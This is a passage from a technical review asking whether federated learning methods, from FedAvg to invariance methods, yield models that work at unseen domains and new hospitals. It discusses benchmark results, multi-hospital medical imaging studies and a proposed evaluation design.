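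Back de Luca and colleagues found that plain FedAvg with suitable augmentation compares well with specialised methods on unseen clients, and that as few as two rounds of communication can be enough. IRM transferred poorly to federated training because its gradients were too sensitive. A poorly chosen augmentation, such as blurring, can make the clients more alike but destroy part of the signal.

Methods are often tested on data that differ from the example that motivates them. *FedSDWC* opens with an example of clients whose images show dogs on grass and cats on snow. Its main reported gains, of 3.0 and 8.1 points over the next best method, are on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, general photograph collections that don't deliberately tie animals to backgrounds.

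Németh and colleagues note that the standard remedies for heterogeneity, including FedProx, SCAFFOLD and adaptive server optimisers, do not explicitly address spurious correlations. Their seven federated datasets separately vary how uneven the classes are, how uneven an irrelevant attribute is, and how strongly class and attribute are linked. FedAvg has weak worst-group accuracy on their version of Waterbirds, a problem that a style benchmark can miss.

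Accuracy can differ greatly between methods when the shortcut is strong and the groups are known. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) reports a federated experiment with a misleading colour cue, where ordinary training reached 0.19% accuracy on the worst group. The paper's own method, which gives each client an adversary that puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss, reached 72.37%. This method requires a group label for every training example, which here means knowing that colour is the problem.

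### Comparisons since 2024

More recent studies have not established that the specialised methods are better, partly because many do not compare them with plain federated averaging. *FedAlign* reports that most earlier methods for federated domain generalisation were unstable across datasets and sometimes did worse than FedAvg and FedProx. All of its baselines also performed much worse as the number of clients grew. Its own method did best in every comparison, but many of the earlier methods also did best in the papers that introduced them.

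*ATR-Bench* (Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues, 2025) compares existing methods without proposing a new one. In the experiments below, the clients hold data from different domains and the test data come from the same domains, so the results measure how well one model works for the participating clients. In FedProto, clients share the average features of each class. The scores are average accuracies in per cent.

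| Method | Digits | Office-Caltech | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.1 | 75.6 | 78.3 |
| FedProx | 59.3 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| SCAFFOLD | 77.4 | 57.8 | 55.3 |
| FedProto | 68.2 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| AFL | 76.9 | 77.1 | 82.2 |

FedProto and AFL beat FedAvg on all three collections, while SCAFFOLD is the best of the five methods on digits and the worst on the other two collections. FedAvg may be undertrained. It recognised 90.4% of the standard MNIST digits in this experiment, but up to 99.4% when Ashraf and colleagues trained it on MNIST alone, so the ranking may partly reflect which methods learn fastest from mixed domains.

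Papers that introduce methods still report larger gains. *FedDAP* (2026), whose method keeps separate class averages for each domain, reports beating FedAvg by 5.6 points on DomainNet, 15.1 on Office-10 and 6.9 on PACS.

Other recent papers leave out FedAvg, although Bai and colleagues had recommended including it in every future evaluation. *FedSDAF* (2025) compares its method with 14 others on unseen domains of PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, but FedAvg is not among them.

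Ren, Gan and Yu (2026) also omit it in *FedUDG*. They study federations in which only a few clients have labels, as when only some hospitals can pay radiologists to annotate scans. Clients without labels train on the shared model's own predictions, but only where two classifiers agree with high confidence. One classifier learns only from true labels, which limits how far a client's peculiarities can distort it.

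Their method, FedUDG, had the highest average accuracy in 12 of 13 settings on PACS, VLCS and part of DomainNet. They chose the final model and FedUDG's settings using only validation data from labelled training clients, so the test domain did not influence these choices. The four competitors designed for unseen domains, including FedIIR, trained only on the labelled clients, whereas on PACS FedUDG also learned from twice as many unlabelled ones. The other four competitors used the unlabelled clients but were not designed for unseen domains. The gain therefore reflects both the unlabelled data and FedUDG's way of using it, and does not show whether FedIIR or its peers beat FedAvg. All the methods shared one learning rate, although Guo and colleagues had found that FedIIR needs smaller steps when its penalty is larger.

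Such comparisons are harder to repeat than they should be. *Flower Hub* (2026) describes federated benchmarks as often tied to custom infrastructure, released as incomplete code and run mainly in simulation. It offers a platform that packages each benchmark with fixed software versions and an explicit evaluation procedure. The benchmark of Bai and colleagues is reusable in this sense, and *HFedATM* (2025) already splits data the same way, with the same three values of $\lambda$.

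### Pretrained models change the baseline

Many newer methods start from a network pretrained on a large general dataset, which raises every method's score, including FedAvg's. *Federated Medical Image Classification under Class and Domain Imbalance* (2026) trained on medical images from several devices. Starting FedAvg from a model pretrained on public data rather than from scratch raised its average accuracy by about three points. The paper's own method, which adds synthetic images, gained nearly three points more and reached 82.4%. Its largest improvement, 6.3 points, was on one of the less represented devices. FedProx reached 76.8% from the same pretrained start, below FedAvg.

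For some tasks, a pretrained model can be used without any federated training. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. In *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* (2026), CLIP alone reached 87.7% on DomainNet. The paper then compares six ways of adapting CLIP across clients with different domains. With the full training data and very uneven classes, three of the six scored below CLIP alone, the worst at 59.9%, and one matched it. The paper's own method did best, at 93.5%. A method that beats FedAvg may therefore still do worse than the model it started from, so a comparison needs both baselines.

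Pretraining also makes it less clear which styles are unseen. FedUDG starts from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, so when photographs are the held-out style in PACS, the network has already trained on photographs before the clients start training. CLIP's training data from the web probably also included sketches, cartoons and paintings. High accuracy on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the model learned invariant features by comparing clients.

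A strong average also does not guarantee good results for every client. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) reports that pretrained models widened the gap between the average client and the worst one when the clients held very different classes of news articles. Lower learning rates did not close the gap. The experiment used a single random seed and varied only the labels, so it is unclear whether the same effect would occur for clients with different scanners.

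## Does federated training across hospitals yield models that work at a new hospital?

Federated training usually gives a new hospital a better model than one trained at a single other hospital. In the few studies that also trained a model on pooled data and tested both outside the federation, the federated model did about as well or better. Some hospitals still get poor results, however. Nearly all the studies use FedAvg or a close variant, so the gains may come from larger and more varied training data rather than from invariant features.

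### Tests at hospitals that took part

Many multi-hospital studies test only on new patients from the participating hospitals. A hospital can use the results to decide whether to join, but not to judge whether the model would work elsewhere.

Small hospitals tend to gain the most from joining federated training. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* (2025) compares ways of training a model that measures angles of the spine and pelvis on images. At a hospital with few images, the average error for one angle was 16.5° with a local model, 6.9° with FedAvg and 7.0° with pooled training. At a hospital with many images, the error was 5.9° with a local model and 5.1° with FedAvg.

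A federated model can also perform slightly worse at a hospital than a model trained only on that hospital's data. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (2025) covers two centres. For predicting a long stay in intensive care at the smaller centre, the best local model scored 0.89, the federated model 0.87, and the larger centre's model 0.82.

*Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* (Bhalla, Dueñas Gaviria and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear failure of FedAvg. The study trained models to predict from CT scans whether pancreatic cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, using 546 patients from hospitals in Bonn, Berlin and Göttingen. Every model started from a network pretrained on 148,000 CT scans. Each hospital set aside a fifth of its patients for testing, and the reported rates imply 108 test patients, only 34 of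 them without spread. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on patients with spread and the accuracy on patients without it. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Training | All (108) | Berlin (32) | Göttingen (40) | Bonn (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | – | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| FedAvg | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Bhalla and colleagues' method | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
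| Pooled data | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

FedAvg predicted spread for almost every patient and recognised only 3 of the 34 without it. Of two other federated methods, one also predicted spread for nearly all patients and the other for almost none. Bhalla and colleagues' own method gives less weight to a hospital whose classifier differs from the shared one, so it reduces the influence of differences between hospitals instead of using them to learn which features are stable.

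The method's score of 0.59 is less than two standard errors above guessing. Berlin and Bonn each had ten test patients without spread, so misclassifying one of them changes the balanced accuracy there by five points. Pooled training reached only 0.60, which suggests the task is hard for reasons other than heterogeneity. Göttingen's patients were part of the training data, although the paper describes Göttingen as a previously unseen domain.

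### Five chest X-ray collections

Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, ran the largest test of this kind on X-rays. They used about 610,000 images from the four collections in Compton and colleagues' study and a fifth, VinDr-CXR, from two hospitals in Vietnam. They simulated the federation on one institution's computers, with each collection acting as one client. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, to recognise six conditions and "no abnormality".

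They first compared local training with FedAvg at participating hospitals, using all the training data. They then left out each collection in turn. To separate the effect of diversity from the effect of size, they trained the federated model on 15,000 images from each of the other four collections and compared it with models trained on 60,000 images from a single collection. The table gives the convolutional network's AUC in per cent, averaged over the seven labels.

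| Test collection | Local model, own data | FedAvg, all five | Models from one other collection, 60,000 images | FedAvg, the other four, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 88.7 | 94.4 | 84.6 to 86.9 | 87.0 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 70.7 to 74.0 | 73.9 |
| CheXpert | 80.8 | 80.8 | 73.0 to 76.5 | 74.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 82.8 | 82.7 | 74.5 to 76.9 | 76.6 |
| PadChest | 88.3 | 89.3 | 80.4 to 82.4 | 82.8 |

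Federated training helped the smaller participating collections but not the two largest, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The effect also varied by condition. At MIMIC-CXR, the AUC for detecting an enlarged heart fell from 80.9% to 78.8%, and at CheXpert the AUC for pneumonia fell from 76.4% to 73.8%.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that diversity of training data matters more than size for performance on collections left out of training, but with equal amounts of data the advantage of federated training is small. The federated model beat the average of the single-collection models by 0.1 to 1.6 points. It never beat the best of them by more than 0.4 points, and at CheXpert it was 2 points worse than the model trained on MIMIC-CXR. The federated vision transformer did slightly better, beating the best single-collection model by 1.1 points at VinDr-CXR and 0.7 at MIMIC-CXR, but it also did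 worse than the best one at CheXpert.

Shared labelling software probably explains the loss at CheXpert. The same software extracted the labels of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from radiologists' reports, so a model trained on one learned the labelling standard of the other. A new hospital may therefore do best with a model from a single hospital that labels as it does. But it may not know which hospital that is, and a poor choice lowers performance by 2 to 4 points. A federated model reduces this risk, which may be its main benefit when the amount of data is fixed.

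Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues then repeated the comparison with all the data. The federated model now beat every single-collection model at all five left-out collections, with both kinds of network. This gain combines the effects of size and diversity, because the federated model also had more training data. For example, the one tested on VinDr-CXR had trained on about 474,000 images, while the largest single collection had 170,000.

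Training on a hospital's own data still had a large advantage. VinDr-CXR's local model reached 88.7% with only 15,000 training images, compared with 87.0% for the federated model trained on 60,000 images from elsewhere. At the other four collections, the local models outperformed the size-matched federated models by 3.5 to 6.3 points, though these local models also had more images.

The study doesn't include a model trained on pooled data, so it doesn't show how much performance federated training loses compared with sharing the data. It also doesn't show whether the models use shortcuts, such as the view from which an X-ray was taken. All the frontal images in VinDr-CXR have the posteroanterior view, which is usual for patients who can stand, while 84.5% of those in CheXpert have the anteroposterior view, which is common for patients in bed. The main results are averaged over all of a hospital's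 patients and aren't reported separately for the two views.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues weighted the loss inversely to how common each label was, which may have weakened the shortcut that Compton and colleagues found when they added a second hospital. If each hospital computed these weights from its own images, patients with a condition and patients without it had equal total weight at every hospital. The weighting would then make hospital and diagnosis nearly unrelated, much as balancing prevalence across hospitals would, but without discarding images.

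### Brain tumours at 71 sites

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022) describes the largest real federation, which trained a model to outline glioblastomas, aggressive brain tumours, on MRI scans. The data came from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Six of these sites, with 590 patients, were kept out of training. The *Dice score* measures how well the model's outline matches an expert's. It is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, and runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

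The project started from a public model trained on 231 patients from 16 sites. At the six left-out sites, the final model's Dice scores were higher than the public model's by 15% for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast agent, 27% for the tumour core, which surgeons usually remove, and 16% for the whole tumour. The final federation had 27 times as many patients, so this result mostly shows that 231 patients were too few.

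An intermediate model trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites did not differ significantly from the final model on 154 left-out patients. Neither did a combination of four models that the four largest hospitals had trained separately, each starting from the public model. The paper suggests that these four models inherited diversity from the public model, and that the intermediate model already agreed with the experts about as well as experts agree with each other. All sites also prepared their scans with the same software, which removes some differences between scanners. For this task, doubling the number of sites had no measurable benefit at new hospitals.

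*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, which used hospitals from the same federation as test sites. Neither of the challenge's two parts tested federated models at unseen hospitals.

In one part, seven teams trained models in a simulated federation of 1,251 patients from 23 sites. They could change how the server selected clients and weighted their models, the learning rate, and the number of local epochs. The winning team trained only on the six largest clients. Six teams used some form of weighted average, usually combining FedAvg's weights with others. The seventh looked for an update that serves all clients' objectives at once, an aim close to FedOMG's, and came last. The ranking combined the quality of the outlines on 570 test patients with training speed, and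 did not separate hospitals that had supplied training data from new ones.

The other part did test new hospitals, but with centrally trained models. Zenk and colleagues sent 41 models to 32 hospitals, 24 of which had contributed no training data, and tested them on 2,625 patients. The best model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most hospitals but noticeably lower at some. The model also failed on individual patients, both at hospitals that had supplied training data and at new ones.

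The organisers told participants which hospital each training scan came from, so this part could have tested using hospitals as environments, but no team developed a method that used this information. Only one model addressed distribution shift, by adapting its normalisation statistics to the test data, and it ranked ninth. Zenk and colleagues conclude that it remains open whether information about shifts during training can make models more robust.

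The labels add further uncertainty. An organiser inspected the outlines for 1,201 test patients and found major errors in 125. In 43 patients, the annotators had marked bright blood as tumour, a mistake that also occurs in the training data. If it occurs at most hospitals, a model that copies it would look accurate at those hospitals, and comparing them would not expose the error. The federation's hospitals also drew their outlines by correcting the output of earlier tumour models, which may favour similar models in the test. According to *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (2026), six teams entered the 2024 challenge, and the best reached mean Dice scores of 0.73 to 0.76.

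### Smaller tests at left-out hospitals

Sarma, Harmon and colleagues (2021) trained a model to outline the prostate on MRI scans in a real federation of three American institutions (*Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing*). Each institution had 80 patients for training and 20 for testing. On 343 scans from a public collection outside the federation, the federated model had a Dice score of 0.889, compared with 0.872, 0.838 and 0.812 for the three single-hospital models.

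The federated model was trained on three times as much data as each single-hospital model, so its gain of 0.017 over the best of them may come only from the larger training set. At the participating hospitals, it scored 0.920, 0.880 and 0.885, compared with 0.925, 0.906 and 0.883 for each hospital's own model. It was more consistent across hospitals, whereas one hospital's model fell to 0.575 on another's patients. Sarma and colleagues did not harmonise the scans or the way experts drew the outlines, which makes this a more realistic test than one with uniform preparation.

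Raggio, Zaffino and Spadea (2026), in *A privacy-preserving federated learning framework for generalizable CBCT to synthetic CT translation*, trained a model to turn cone-beam CT scans into images like ordinary CT. Cone-beam scans are the lower-quality scans that radiotherapy machines take before treatment. Three European centres provided 167 patients for training, and a fourth centre, with 60 patients, was left out of training. The model's average error at the fourth centre was 75.2 Hounsfield units (the scale of CT brightness), compared with 85.9, 64.4 and 74.2 units at the three training centres. However, each of the training-centre figures comes from only four patients.

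The left-out centre used the same make of cone-beam scanner as two of the training centres. The centre with a different make took part in training, so its good result does not show that the model works on an unfamiliar scanner. To test that, Raggio and colleagues would have to leave that centre out and train on the other three. They also trained no single-centre or pooled models, so there is no baseline to compare with the error of 75.2. Adding FedProx's penalty to FedAvg changed the error by less than one unit. Much of the error came from patients whose two scans did not line up, which no training method can fix.

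Three studies include a pooled model and test outside the training cohort.

- *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* (2026) compares models that diagnose diseases from clinical records. At health facilities outside the federation, both federated models did better than the pooled one. The paper's hypothesis is that averaging noisier updates acts as regularisation against domain shift, and the benchmark result on Camelyon17, where FedAvg also beat pooled training, is consistent with this.
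- *Exploring the limits of localization* (2026) uses 43,926 heart operations at 23 hospitals to predict kidney injury. Its federated method is stacking, which combines the predictions of several models instead of averaging their parameters. Both stacking and pooled training beat single-hospital models on later patients and in external validation, and hospitals with few operations gained most.
- *Swarm learning network for privacy-preserving and collaborative deep learning assisted diagnosis* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.953 for detecting fractures in 800 patients from outside the original cohort, compared with 0.961 for the pooled model, a difference that was not significant. On a measure that also covers locating the fracture, the gap was larger (0.846 against 0.896). New patients are also not necessarily patients of a new hospital.

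### What produces the gains

These studies can show that a model trained at several hospitals transfers better than one trained at a single hospital, but they rarely separate the possible reasons, which include more images, more varied images, a better match of labelling standards and steadier training. Only Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues held the amount of data equal, and when they did, their gain over the best single collection nearly disappeared. FedAvg's successes are also weak evidence that it learns invariant features, since averaging keeps any shortcut that most hospitals share.

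General training quality may explain many differences between methods. *FL-MedSegBench* (2026) tests federated methods for outlining organs and other structures on five unseen datasets. Methods that did well at the participating hospitals also tended to do well on the unseen data, and FedAvg's performance was moderate but stable on all five. The paper concludes that improving performance at the participating hospitals may be a more direct way to make models work at new ones than using techniques aimed at unseen domains. That is plausible for outlining, where the structure is usually visible, but a diagnostic model could do well at the participating hospitals by relying on shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

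External tests are uncommon. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered tested on outside data and none tested robustness to domain shift. The federated studies above mostly report averages over a hospital's patients, not worst-group accuracy.

### Invariance methods at a new hospital

No published study appears to have treated each hospital as one client, trained a model with IRM, FL Games or FedIIR, and tested it both at a hospital left out of training and for reliance on known shortcuts, though a few come close.

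*FedDAPL* (2025) tests domain-adversarial training at unseen medical imaging sites. A second network learns to predict from the features which site an image came from, while the feature extractor learns to prevent this. With pooled data, the technique clearly outperformed ERM. Neither FedAvg nor a simple federated version of the technique matched that result, but adding a penalty like FedProx's to the federated version recovered the gains.

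This is the best evidence so far that site information can improve a federated model at new sites. However, removing site information from the features does not guarantee an invariant predictor. Like other methods that match features across sites without regard to the diagnosis, the technique may suppress real signs of disease where prevalence differs between sites.

In Bai and colleagues' benchmark, gradient masking did worse than FedAvg at Camelyon17's unseen hospital, but the clients were artificial divisions of three hospitals' slides. Other methods for new hospitals target appearance. *FedStain* (2026) models the statistics of tissue staining and reports 95.0% accuracy at the hardest Camelyon17 hospital, higher than FedAvg and three methods for unseen domains in the same experiments. *TreeFedDG* (2025) attributes poor generalisation to "global drift", in which averaging moves the shared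 model away from the direction that would generalise, and changes how the server combines the models. Neither method checks whether a feature predicts the diagnosis equally well at every hospital.

### A design that would answer the question

The five chest X-ray collections would be enough for a first test, with each collection acting as one client.

1. Leave out one collection at a time and train on the other four. Compare FedAvg with an invariance method such as FedIIR, and include pooled training and the best single-hospital model as references.
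2. Choose each method's settings without using the left-out collection. For each setting, train on three collections and validate on the fourth. There are ten ways to leave out two of five collections, so eight settings need 80 training runs per method, plus five final runs. FedAvg must get the same number of runs.
3. Report worst-group accuracy as well as the average at each left-out hospital, with the cut-off for a positive prediction fixed beforehand. The groups should include patients with and without the disease, and patients with each view.
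4. Repeat the training with a deliberately planted shortcut and measure how much each method loses.

In Zech and colleagues' experiment, unequal prevalence at two training hospitals lowered the AUC at a third. The last step could adapt this design to federated training by sampling the four training collections once with equal prevalence and once with very unequal prevalence. If FedAvg's AUC at the left-out hospital falls when prevalence is unequal and the invariance method's does not, the method has suppressed the shortcut. The equal-prevalence run is a necessary control because an invariance method can also lose accuracy by discarding real signs of disease when prevalence differs.

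The X-rays should also include known shortcuts that the researchers did not plant, such as chest drains, which someone would have to mark in the test images. The useful measure is accuracy on pneumothorax patients without a drain. If drains predict pneumothorax at all five hospitals, the invariance method will probably fail this test along with FedAvg.

Each left-out hospital needs enough ill patients to measure accuracy reliably. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 patients and 14.5 points with ten. In ChestX-ray14, 1.3% of X-rays show pneumonia, and at that rate 100 cases require about 7,700 test images. Having few hospitals also limits the conclusions. With five hospitals, one of two equally good methods would score higher at all five in about one of 16 experiments. A convincing answer would therefore need more hospitals, or gains much larger than the one or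 two points typical of these comparisons.
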